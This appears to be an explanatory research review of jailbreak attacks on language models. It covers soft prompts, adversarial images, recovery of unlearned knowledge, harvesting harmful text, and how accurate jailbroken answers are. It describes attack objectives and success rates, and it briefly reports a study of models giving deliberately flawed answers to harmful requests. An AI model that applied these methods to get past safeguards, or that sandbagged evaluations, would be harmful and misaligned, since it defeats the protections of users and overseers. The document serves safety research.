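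Carlini and colleagues measured how often searches over words failed, using tests for GPT-2 that they knew were solvable because they had already found solutions by brute force. The task in each test was to find a prompt that would make the model produce a particular rare but harmless continuation. The better of two leading search methods solved 11.1% of the tests, or 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. When such a method failed against a safety-trained model, the failure was therefore weak evidence that the model was safe. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better searches would succeed, and later ones did. One of the word-based attacks that Schwinn and colleagues used for comparison worked on every request to three models, although it needed a hand-designed template for each model.

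### One request at a time, or all of them at once

Schwinn and colleagues presented their main results at NeurIPS 2024. They used requests from HarmBench to attack versions of Vicuna, Mistral and Llama-2 with about 7 billion parameters. They also attacked versions of Mistral and Llama 3 that had undergone circuit breaking, extra training meant to disrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful material. The developers of circuit breaking had reported success rates close to zero for nearly every attack they tried.

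An individual attack optimises a new soft prompt for each request. Schwinn and colleagues report that it succeeded on 100% of requests for all five models and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Three of the four word-based attacks succeeded on at most 23.3% of requests to the circuit-broken Mistral and on none to the circuit-broken Llama 3, and no template existed for the fourth. A soft prompt took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds to compute on average, compared with 3.5 to 37 minutes for the word-based attacks.

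A universal attack looks for one soft prompt that works for many requests. It minimises the average loss over N requests xᵢ, each with its own agreeable opening yᵢ:

(1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, e, yᵢ)

A universal soft prompt optimised on half of the requests succeeded on 91.6% of the other half for Llama-2, 97.5% for the circuit-broken Mistral and 96.25% for the circuit-broken Llama 3. An attacker can therefore do the optimisation once and reuse the result. Because the vectors contained nothing about the new requests, they must have acted on the models' general tendency to refuse rather than on their responses to particular subjects.

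### Counting the best of twenty answers

The figure of 100% depends on a generous way of counting. Schwinn and colleagues generated an answer at 20 points during the optimisation and counted the request as a success if the judge found any of the answers harmful. An earlier version of the paper, which judged success by the absence of refusal phrases, also reported whether the attack had succeeded at the first point where the model produced the intended opening. In one comparison, counting successes at any point raised the success rate from 68.5% to 100%. The gap was widest for Llama-2 and small for the other models.

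The cumulative rate is a suitable measure for an attacker who can discard failures, but a poor measure of how reliable any one soft prompt is. If each answer had an independent 68.5% chance of success, four answers would be enough to reach 99%. The judge's errors also accumulate, as they do with repeated sampling. The comparison with word-based attacks is fair only if those attacks also had 20 chances.

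The paper's appendix raises another doubt. The researchers scored 100 tokens that the model generated after the request, the soft prompt and the target opening. The wording suggests that the software supplied that opening. If so, the test combined a soft prompt with a prefill. A prefill alone would have obtained some of the same answers, but the comparison attacks didn't include a prefill. An answer of 100 tokens is also too short to contain much detailed help.

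More optimisation didn't always help. In the earlier version, universal soft prompts from the end of the search did worse than those from earlier steps, and on Vicuna the success rate fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as the soft prompts grew longer. The loss measures only the opening, so a soft prompt can become very good at producing it without improving what follows. On Llama-2, however, a lower loss generally went with more toxic answers, so the objective is a reasonable guide to harm if the search stops early enough.

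Schwinn and colleagues also checked whether the vectors, which don't correspond to any language in the model's training text, made its writing worse. The attacked models' answers had lower perplexity than their normal ones. A toxicity classifier rated the attacked answers significantly more toxic for Llama-2 and Mistral, but not for Vicuna. Neither measure shows that the answers were useful, because repetitive text also has low perplexity and a toxicity classifier responds more to offensive language than to dangerous information. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't check whether the answers were correct, or whether making a model start by agreeing to a request leads it to invent more.

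### The comparison with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the obvious alternative for someone who has the weights. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful conversations, and after 50 steps the model gave harmful answers to 88.8% of the test requests. The universal soft prompt reached the same rate in 9 optimisation steps and 91.6% in 20. It also needed about a quarter of the memory and no examples of harmful text.

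The gap of less than three percentage points is not good evidence that soft prompts work better. Schwinn and colleagues reported the same 88.8% for fine-tuning in the earlier version, against 93.6% for the soft prompt, although they used different test requests and a different way of judging success. An attacker with more harmful examples or more time could probably improve on the fine-tuning result. The saving in memory is a more convincing advantage, because fine-tuning must track changes to the weights, while a soft prompt changes only a few vectors. This matters most for large models that barely fit on the attacker's hardware.

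Unlike a fine-tuned model, a soft prompt works only where the software accepts vectors as input. Schwinn and colleagues partly got around this by applying a universal soft prompt to Llama-2 and asking the attacked model to write jailbreak prompts in ordinary words, which it normally refused to do. With 200 candidates for each unseen request, these prompts succeeded on 43.6% of requests. The researchers take this as a sign that soft prompts could help attackers reach hosted models, but the evidence is weak because they used so many candidates per request.

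### Recovering what a model was trained to forget

Developers sometimes try to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or information useful for making weapons, through further training called unlearning. This training is meant to leave everything else intact. Asking the model directly is a poor test of whether unlearning worked, because a model can fail to give an answer that its weights still contain.

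Schwinn and colleagues tried soft prompts on a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. They wrote 55 questions with short answers and optimised the soft prompts to elicit openings that agreed to answer but didn't contain the answer. When asked who Harry's godfather was, the unlearned model described a wealthy family in a detective novel, but with a soft prompt added it named Sirius Black.

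| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original Llama-2, no attack | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, no attack | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, best earlier extraction method | 9.0% |
| Unlearned model, a soft prompt for each question | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, one universal soft prompt | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples, no soft prompt | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, soft prompt and random sampling | 38.2% |

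The soft-prompt results in the table include answers read from the network's intermediate layers. With answers from the final layer alone, the universal soft prompt recovered 25.5%.

With the universal soft prompt, the unlearned model scored nearly as high as the original, but it got credit if any of its many answers was right, whereas the original model had one try. Repeated sampling would have raised the original model's score too. Repeatedly sampling the unlearned model at a high temperature did almost as well as using the soft prompt, so much of the "forgotten" material could be recovered without one.

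The researchers also tested soft prompts on TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts that a model couldn't work out from general knowledge. They trained Llama-2 on these facts and then used two standard unlearning methods to make it forget 1% of them. They measured recovery with ROUGE-1, which scores how many words an answer shares with the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. The unlearned models scored 0.28 and 0.26 without an attack, and between 0.49 and 0.54 with soft prompts. ROUGE-1 is a crude measure, however, because an answer can share many common words with the correct one and still get the fact wrong.

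### Suppressed knowledge and removed knowledge

If training had removed a fact from the weights, only an input that contained the fact could bring it back. A soft prompt optimised for a single question might contain it, because the prompt's thousands of numbers leave plenty of room to force a particular output. Universal soft prompts avoid this problem. Schwinn and colleagues optimised one on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions, and with it the model answered 28.6% of the rest correctly. The prompt can't have supplied the missing names, because it was optimised on other questions and towards openings without answers. The names must have come from the weights, so the unlearning had mainly suppressed them.

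In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used universal attacks for the same reason in a much larger experiment. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove biological knowledge that could help somebody make a weapon, and saved several versions from each. Including one model released by other researchers, they had 65 models. They then ran five attacks that changed only the wording of the prompt and six, including a soft prompt, that tampered with the model's internal state or weights.

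The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions for four of the methods. Guessing would give about 25%.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
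| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

After the best tampering attack, the model treated with Erasure of Language Memory was as accurate as the original. Fine-tuning was especially effective, and for six of the eight methods a single adjustment of the weights raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, which might have retaught the model a little, but one adjustment on 64 short examples can hardly have retaught it that much. Tamper Attack Resistance resisted the attacks best, but Che and colleagues discount this result because the model had lost much of its ability to write fluently.

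The results give developers good reason to distrust claims that knowledge has been removed from a model if the evidence comes only from ordinary questions. They don't show that removal is impossible. A failed attack wouldn't prove that removal had succeeded either, because a stronger attack might still recover the knowledge. Suppression may be useful for a hosted model if the provider also limits how often and in what ways people can query it, but anyone with access to an open-weight model can recover suppressed knowledge with a short optimisation.

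### Images that act as soft prompts

A text-only chatbot doesn't accept vectors from its users, but a model that reads images takes them in indirectly. In a typical vision-language model, an encoder first converts the picture I into a set of vectors, f(I). A further layer, W, converts these into vectors of the kind the language model uses for tokens:

e = W · f(I)

The language model processes e alongside the embeddings of the user's words. Unlike word embeddings, which are limited to the vocabulary, the vectors from an image can take an almost continuous range of values, so the image in effect supplies a soft prompt.

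An attacker who has the weights can put this expression for e into the loss and calculate how each pixel affects the probability of a chosen opening. The attacker then adjusts the pixels rather than the vectors. This allows less freedom than a direct soft prompt, because some vectors correspond to no possible image, but the finished attack is an ordinary picture file. The attack may not work on a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

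Two groups described the attack within weeks of each other in 2023. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, call it technically identical to prompt tuning. Instead of an agreeable opening, they used 66 derogatory sentences, y₁ … y₆₆, and searched for the image that minimised

−Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | I)

This objective contains no harmful request. The researchers then showed the finished image to the model together with requests it normally refused. One image led models to comply with many kinds of harmful request, including requests for instructions for violent crimes unrelated to the 66 sentences. They observed this in three open models, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. They attribute it to the image working like a few examples in a prompt, from which the model infers a general harmful manner and applies it to new subjects.

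They also ran the same attack with real words instead of an image, and the search took about 12 times as much computation. An image occupies 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4, and by their count there are about 10^362,507 possible images of the required size, compared with at most 10^128 sequences of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. This count exaggerates the advantage of images, because the encoder would not distinguish between a great many of them. More importantly, pixels can be changed by small amounts, which lets the search follow the gradient.

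Carlini and colleagues tested whether a determined search for bad inputs could defeat safety training. Their two word-based attacks made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. Their image-based attacks succeeded in every case on four open vision-language models, including two versions of MiniGPT-4 built on Vicuna. This is strong evidence that the word-based attacks mostly failed on Vicuna because the searches were weak. However, to count as a success, the output only had to contain a particular toxic word or phrase. In one example, the attacked model gave poor advice on committing a crime, which the researchers attributed to the model's limited ability.

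### Soft prompts as a stress test

Evaluators now also use soft prompts to estimate how a model would fare against attacks not yet invented. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building for several times the load it is likely to carry. Soft prompts can provide such a margin because every token has an embedding, which makes every prompt of real words a soft prompt too. The best soft prompt of a given length must therefore achieve a loss at least as low as the best word prompt of that length. If a perfect search found no soft prompt that worked, no word prompt of the same length would work under the same objective. But real searches are imperfect, and a soft prompt that works may have an effect that no words can reproduce, so neither a failed attack nor a successful one settles how safe a hosted model is.

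Che and colleagues used their 65 unlearned models to check whether the soft-prompt test predicts the success of other attacks. When soft prompts recovered more knowledge from a model, the five prompt attacks tended to recover more as well. The correlations were weaker for a confidential attack supplied by the UK AI Security Institute, though pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text remained useful predictors of its success. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine models, eight of which had extra training to refuse harmful requests. They found no clear correlation with the prompt attacks, which they attribute to the small number of models, but the tampering attacks did correlate well with a commercial attack that uses several turns of conversation.

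Fine-tuning was the better choice for a cautious estimate of the worst case. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and it matched or exceeded the confidential attack on 60 of them. All the models derived from Llama-3-8B, so the pattern may not hold for others. *TamperBench* (2026), a newer toolkit for testing resistance to tampering, measures general ability as well as harmful answers, which would help distinguish an attack that recovers knowledge from one that leaves the model incoherent.

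There is little evidence on newer models. *Embedding Poisoning* (2025) describes an attack that slightly alters the embeddings of words in the request instead of adding vectors, and reports success rates of up to 96.43% across six open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Words that carry much of a request's harmful meaning were especially vulnerable. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) instead adjusts the input embeddings to make answers safer without retraining the model. Other researchers use soft-prompt attacks during training to make models more resistant.

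These experiments did not include large reasoning models. In such a model, a soft prompt optimised for the opening of the response might, like a prefill, affect only the reasoning and not the final answer. The attacker could optimise for the final answer instead, but would then have to account for a long stretch of reasoning that changes whenever the vectors change. The attack would lose much of the speed that made it attractive on older models.

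## Collecting harmful text from an aligned model and what it is worth

The paper that introduced the cost value model also warned that people could use apparently safe models as a source of harmful data. To test one use for such data, Wang and colleagues steered two models into writing harmful answers, then used the answers to build an image that made the models comply without steering. The answers worked much better for this than hand-written text. But text that works well as material for another attack may not be true or useful to a reader.

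### Attacking a model with its own answers

The experiment used versions of the vision-language model MiniGPT-4 built on LLaMA-2-chat 7B and Vicuna-13B, the models that had written the harmful answers. Wang and colleagues used an image as a soft prompt and adjusted it to make the collected answers more probable. For comparison, they made a second image using 60 hand-written texts from the work of Qi, Henderson and colleagues instead.

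They tested the images on 40 hand-written harmful instructions, with ten answers to each, and on 400 questions from SafeRLHF. As before, only concrete harmful content counted as a success. The last column shows the results with an image made for the other model.

| Model and requests | Hand-written targets | Collected answers as targets | Image made for the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-chat 7B, 40 instructions | 16.5% | 77.0% | 8.25% |
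| LLaMA-2-chat 7B, SafeRLHF | 8.25% | 77.0% | 11.75% |
| Vicuna-13B, 40 instructions | 67.0% | 91.0% | 21.0% |
| Vicuna-13B, SafeRLHF | 54.5% | 71.5% | 39.75% |

The LLaMA-2 result is striking because steering never obtained concrete answers to more than 39.18% of the questions in the main experiment. The two experiments used different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But someone collecting text can discard the failures, so an attack that usually fails may supply enough material for one that usually works.

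Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to where the answers came from. Steering picks from tokens that the model already considers fairly likely, so the image has less to change. If a typical token has a probability of 0.3 in an answer the model wrote under steering and 0.05 in someone else's text, the loss per token starts at about 1.2 for the model's answer and 3.0 for the other text. On the Vicuna version, optimisation reached a lower loss with the collected answers. This shows that the answers were easier to reproduce, but not necessarily that they make a stronger attack.

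The gain has several other possible explanations. Wang and colleagues describe the hand-written texts as harmful instructions, but Qi, Henderson and colleagues had built their attack on derogatory sentences, and models attacked with these texts often produced slurs instead of answering the question. The collected texts were answers to harmful questions, the kind of text that scored well on the test. Wang and colleagues don't report how many answers they collected, so a larger set may also account for part of the gain. The second group of test questions came from SafeRLHF, the same dataset as the cost value model's training questions.

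A better comparison would use the same number of answers to the same questions, written by a model with no safety training. If those answers worked equally well, an attacker would have no reason to steer the aligned model. The experiment gives good evidence that harmful answers are better targets than insults, but little evidence that the aligned model has to write them itself.

The figures for transfer between models are harder to interpret. There is no result for MiniGPT-4 with an ordinary image. Without steering, Vicuna answered 13% to 61% of a different set of questions, depending on the chat template, so a rate of 39.75% may be close to its normal behaviour. In three of the four tests, the transferred image did worse than an image made for the target model from hand-written text.

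### Who else might want the text

Whether harmful text has to be correct depends on what someone does with it.

| Use | Must the text be correct? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Targets for another attack | No | Wang and colleagues used answers obtained by steering |
| Information for a person | Yes | Experiments on steering measured harmfulness, not accuracy |
| Abusive messages in bulk | No | Attacked models produce abusive text, but the experiments didn't use it against anyone |
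| Training another model to comply | Usually not | Experiments used harmful text from other sources |
| Training a safety filter | Usually not | Researchers used a prefill to generate harmful requests |

Harassing messages only have to be fluent and hurtful, and a small model can write them. Emulated disalignment made models give abusive replies even to harmless questions. Someone who wanted thousands of harassing messages would gain little by extracting them from a highly capable model, because writing them doesn't require the extra knowledge.

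Training another model to comply takes little text. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that ten adversarial examples can undo a model's refusals. The examples don't have to be harmful instructions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Neither experiment used text from steering or soft prompts, but such text would probably work, since even a false answer to a harmful request gives a model practice in complying.

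An attacker may also have suitable text already. The public dataset SafeRLHF contains harmful answers, and both the cost value model and the unsafe model in weak-to-strong jailbreaking were trained on such text. The attacker therefore needs harmful text to collect more of it. Collection adds text in the target's own style or on subjects that the public datasets don't cover.

### Harmful text as training data for filters

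Defenders also need harmful text to train safety filters, which are separate models that flag harmful requests or answers. A filter can only learn to do this from examples, and safety-trained models are a poor source of them because they tend to refuse when asked to write a harmful request for use in training.

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) got around this with a prefill in *HarmAug*. They wanted a filter small enough to run on a phone, but the existing training data had too little variety for a small model to learn well. They got a safety-trained 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma to write 100,000 new harmful requests by starting its answers for it. One model then wrote a refusal to each request, and another, fine-tuned on adversarial examples, wrote a harmful answer. Llama-Guard-3, a large existing filter, labelled the results, and they trained the small filter on this labelled data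 together with the original data.

Lee and colleagues measured the small filter's performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a filter catches more harmful material while flagging little that is harmless. The filter's average over four benchmarks rose from 0.796 to 0.836. Llama-Guard-3, which has 8 billion parameters compared with the small filter's 435 million, scored 0.772. But the small filter's score fell slightly on one benchmark, WildGuardMix, and its average F1 score, which measures performance at a single cut-off, rose only from 0.727 to 0.736.

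This is the clearest case of a defender benefiting from the attacks, although only the requests came from the prefilled model and the harmful answers came from fine-tuning. Whether the answers were correct hardly mattered, because the filter had to recognise what people might ask for and what a compliant reply looks like, and a reply with the wrong quantities would look much the same.

Large developers have easier ways to get harmful text than attacking their own models. Anthropic trained its constitutional classifiers, filters that screen conversations with its Claude models, on synthetic examples that language models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A developer can also keep a version of its model that was not trained to refuse and collect harmful examples from it. Text from attacks is probably more valuable to outside researchers, who have only the released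 model.

### Concrete answers and correct answers

A person who wants to act on an answer needs it to be true, but the measure that Wang and colleagues used doesn't test truth. As an example of a success, their paper presents a reply that gives an exact figure for what a named woman still owes on her mortgage. A model has no way of knowing that figure, and the reply counts because it is specific. In another example of a steered answer, Vicuna is asked for its owner's phone PIN and offers "1234".

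As early as 2024, *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* concluded that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, in which a model invents plausible material. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tried to measure how common this is. They took 322 multi-step answers from five collections and found that almost 95% of the corresponding requests asked how to do something. An answer to such a request can fail because one step is wrong or the steps are out of order.

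Their evaluator splits an answer into steps and searches the web for evidence about each one. It then identifies which steps depend on others, checks their order, and scores whether somebody could follow the whole procedure. They applied it to answers that existing benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Answers checked | Judged invalid |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 51.0% |
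| WildGuardMix | 49 | 34.7% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 22.1% |
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0.0% |

The samples are small, and the percentages measure disagreement between the evaluator and the original labels. Nobody independently established which was right. The evaluator may also be too generous to vague answers. Wu and colleagues checked 553 answers from their test sets for detail and found that only about 60% of those in scope were specific enough to be useful. Some vague instructions had passed the main evaluation.

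Models can also give wrong answers on purpose. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could answer harmful requests with convincing but deliberately flawed instructions. Wu and colleagues selected 154 such answers and gave them to several judges. StrongREJECT, which rewards answers for being specific and convincing, labelled 95.5% of them as successes. The new evaluator labelled 42.2% as successes, which was the lowest rate of any judge but still high. Wu and colleagues didn't separately confirm that every answer was wrong.

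These error rates strongly affect how useful a judge is for sorting a collection. Suppose 400 of 1,000 harmful answers are correct, and a judge passes all 400. If it also passes 95.5% of the wrong answers, 573 of them remain, and the share of correct answers rises only from 40% to 41%. With a false-pass rate of 42.2%, the share rises to 61%. A reader with enough expertise could sort the answers more accurately, but would also have less need of the collection.

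### Measuring the jailbreak tax

Checking whether harmful answers are correct takes expertise and may be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse harmless questions. If a model has learned to refuse arithmetic questions, for example, researchers can attack the refusal and then check the model's answers.

They did this in three ways. First, they instructed the model not to answer questions on a subject, in a part of the prompt that the attacks couldn't change. Second, they fine-tuned the model to refuse such questions. Third, they relied on the model's existing safety training, and rewrote school mathematics problems to count bombs or illegal drugs. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of these. The odd wording might have made the problems harder, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only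 the problems that the model could solve in that form.

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's original accuracy that an attack destroys:

tax = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

A₀ is the accuracy of the model before it learned to refuse the subject, and A₁ is its accuracy under attack, counting only the questions it answers. Leaving out refusals keeps the quality of the answers separate from the attack's success rate. If a model solves 90% of problems before refusal training and 45% of those it answers under attack, the tax is 50%, whether the attack gets past the refusal every time or one time in ten.

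Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 models and some of them on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest drop in accuracy came from PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies. PAIR reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by 91%. The unattacked model solved 93.9% of these problems, so under attack it would have been right on fewer than one in ten of those it answered. On the problems about bombs and drugs, PAIR and a related attack got Claude to answer more than 99% of the time, and no attack reduced accuracy by more than 26%.

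Other attacks barely reduced the model's accuracy. Fine-tuning largely preserved it in biology and mathematics, as did many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance. Telling the model to disregard the instruction to refuse had no effect on accuracy. The model evidently still had its original knowledge, and the losses seen with other attacks came from the attack methods themselves. An attack's success rate did not indicate how much accuracy the model would lose.

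None of the eight attacks steers decoding with a second model or uses a soft prompt, so the 91% figure can't be applied to attacks that do. Their tax may be lower, because a soft prompt or a prefill leaves the request in its original words, whereas PAIR changes the context around a question and can distract the model from it. But they can also make answers worse. Prefills that bypassed the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B made it much worse at mathematics, and steering can change a token in the middle of an answer where a particular number or name belongs.

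The nearest evidence for soft prompts comes from the unlearning experiment in which Schwinn and colleagues recovered correct names from the Harry Potter books. This shows that the method can bring out true facts, but recalling a single name is much easier than giving a correct procedure, because errors in a procedure accumulate. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten will be right about 60% of the time. At 90% per step, this falls to about 35%. A loss of accuracy that looks small on a test of single facts could therefore ruin many sets of instructions.

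### A smaller tax on stronger models

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the jailbreak tax shrinks as models improve. The tax had offered some reassurance, because the most elaborate attacks seemed to spoil the answers they obtained. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested five of the company's models with 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions. Under attack, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as it could, lost 7.7%.

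Nikolić and colleagues found no such trend among Llama models of 8 to 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks put the request into a cipher, and a weaker model often fails because it can't decode the question. The stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. With attacks that used no cipher, the loss was already below 10% for Sonnet 4, a mid-range model, and changed little after that.

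Stronger models still lost more on questions that required reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which benefited most from reasoning, and 12.0% on a test that mainly required recall. In a preliminary experiment where Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. That version of the model did not refuse requests, so the whole loss came from the burden of the attack.

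There are two reasons to think the averages understate how much the attacks impair a model's performance. First, all the questions were multiple choice, so a model could get some right by guessing. With four options, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 74% is a relative loss of 7.5%, but the loss is 11% when measured from the 25% expected from guessing. Second, Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy separately from whether an attack worked, and most of the 28 attacks no longer get past Anthropic's filters. An optimised string of characters that has no effect on a model's refusals may well have no effect on its answers to biology questions either, and including such attacks would make the average loss smaller.

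They recommend that developers stop counting on attacks to degrade a model's answers when arguing that the model is safe. This is sound advice for attacks in general, and the trend probably extends to some decoding-time attacks, but the study did not test soft prompts or steering with a second model. It also used harmless questions in place of harmful ones, as Nikolić and colleagues did.

### What novices achieved with a model's help

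Even a correct answer may not help someone who lacks the skill to use it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other half could use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

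The trial ran with the developers' safety classifiers switched off, so participants didn't face the filters that an attacker normally would. This makes the result especially relevant to jailbreaks. Switching off a classifier doesn't remove a model's other safeguards, such as refusal training.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
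| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The difference in the main outcome was far from statistically significant, and the cell culture result fell just short of significance. In an analysis devised afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that access to a model multiplied the chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a slight hindrance or a considerable benefit. Participants with models also got further on average, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

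Part of the problem was that models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants who used models asked for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense for manual skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The trial is too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also tested novices using models that newer ones have surpassed, so it sets no upper limit on what a trained biologist, or anyone with a newer model, could do. Participants could also ask follow-up questions and upload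 photographs of their work, which a static collection of saved answers doesn't allow.

### Compared with abliteration, fine-tuning and search

Most decoding attacks require the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights has simpler options. Abliteration and fine-tuning are done once, whereas steering slows down every answer. Abliterated models complied with most harmful requests in the FAR.AI study, and evidence from Nikolić and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning largely preserves accuracy. Steering therefore looks like an unnecessarily slow way to collect harmful text in bulk from an open-weight model.

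Nikolić and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether someone could have found the harmful information a model gives by searching the internet. The trial by Hong and colleagues addresses this directly because its control group had internet access, and the models added a modest benefit at best. A public web page also has an author and sometimes critics, which gives a reader more to go on than a model's unsupported claim. An attack adds least when the request is for general facts.

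Collecting harmful text is worth taking seriously because of hosted models, which people can't download. The most capable models are hosted, and nobody outside the developer can abliterate them. If a provider's interface lets users interfere with decoding, they may get better answers than any open-weight model would give. The provider can close the gap in its interface within a day, but it can't recall text that somebody has already saved, shared or used to train another model. People without the skill to run an attack could also read the collected text.

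Prefilling may also have an advantage on some open-weight models. In the FAR.AI team's comparison of answer quality, which did not assess correctness, prefilling beat abliteration on GPT-OSS-120B but not on the Qwen models. An attacker who cared about quality might try both methods.

These studies tested what researchers could obtain, not what criminals do. The experimental evidence suggests that collecting text from an open-weight model adds little risk, because abliteration produces similar text with less effort. The risk from a hosted model could be larger, depending on how much control over decoding its provider allows. To measure that risk, researchers could make a strong hosted model refuse a harmless technical subject, then extract answers by each method the interface permits. They could compare the accuracy of those answers with that of the best abliterated model's answers and of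 what a competent person finds by searching.

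## Attacks hidden in images and shared components

Besides the collection of harmful text, Wang and colleagues warned of covert attacks, but they used the phrase only in their abstract and didn't define it. It could refer to an input that looks harmless to a person, an input that gets past an automated filter, or a component altered before the victim installs it. These situations involve different attackers and different victims.

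| What the attacker conceals | Attacker | Who is harmed | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change to an image, from the person looking at it | Somebody who posts or sends the image | The person who asks a model about it | The weights of the victim's model, or of one similar enough |
| A harmful request, from a filter | Usually the user | Anyone the answer helps to hurt, and the provider | The model's input and, for the strongest attacks, the filter's weights |
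| A change to a component, from whoever installs it | Somebody who distributes models or prompts | The developer who installs it, and that developer's customers | An account on a public download site |

In an ordinary jailbreak, the user is the attacker and already knows the image is unusual, so its appearance matters only if a moderator reviews it or the attacker plants it for somebody else.

Wang and colleagues tested only the ordinary case. Neither their paper nor its appendix states a limit on how far the optimisation could change the picture, and they didn't test whether people or filters would notice the change. They submitted the image with openly harmful text questions, which a text filter could have blocked whatever the image looked like. The experiment shows that an image can jailbreak a model, but it is not evidence of a covert attack in any of the three senses.

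### Images planted for somebody else

A planted image has to change what the model tells an innocent user without making the answer look suspicious. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, 2024) altered pictures so that a model still answers questions about them sensibly, but with a slant the attacker chose. In one example, a user asks about a share price chart, and the hidden change makes the reply optimistic or pessimistic.

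Researchers tested the altered images on three open-weight models. On MiniGPT-4, the images raised the share of positive answers from 18% to 44%. Across the three models, 33% to 51% of answers contained an advertisement the attacker wanted, and 22% to 31% contained a web link the attacker chose. But on InstructBLIP, images meant to produce negative answers reduced the share of negative answers from 26% with unaltered images to 18%.

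Another language model judged about 96% of the answers relevant to the question and the picture. With images from an earlier jailbreak method, none of the answers were relevant. A person who asked what a photograph showed and received unrelated abuse would know something was wrong, so jailbreak images of that kind work poorly for deceiving a victim.

The evidence that people would overlook the changes is weaker. Zhang and colleagues limited how much each pixel could change, relied on an earlier study of what people notice, and calculated automated similarity scores. The altered images scored about 0.35 to 0.37 for structural similarity, close to the 0.38 to 0.39 for images with ordinary edits. But those edits included flipping, which anyone comparing the two versions would notice, although in practice the victim usually has no original to compare.

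### Moving an image from one model to another

Optimising an image to attack a model requires access to the model's weights. If the weights are secret, the attacker has to optimise the image on an open-weight model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

Wang and colleagues reported success rates of 8.25% to 39.75% when transferring attacks between two versions of MiniGPT-4. This was a favourable case for transfer because both versions use the same type of image encoder.

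In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested transfer much more thoroughly, on over 40 open-weight models. A language model scored how harmful and useful the answers were. Every optimised image succeeded against the model it was made for. Images made for a single model had little or no effect on any other, even when the two shared an image encoder or a language model. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

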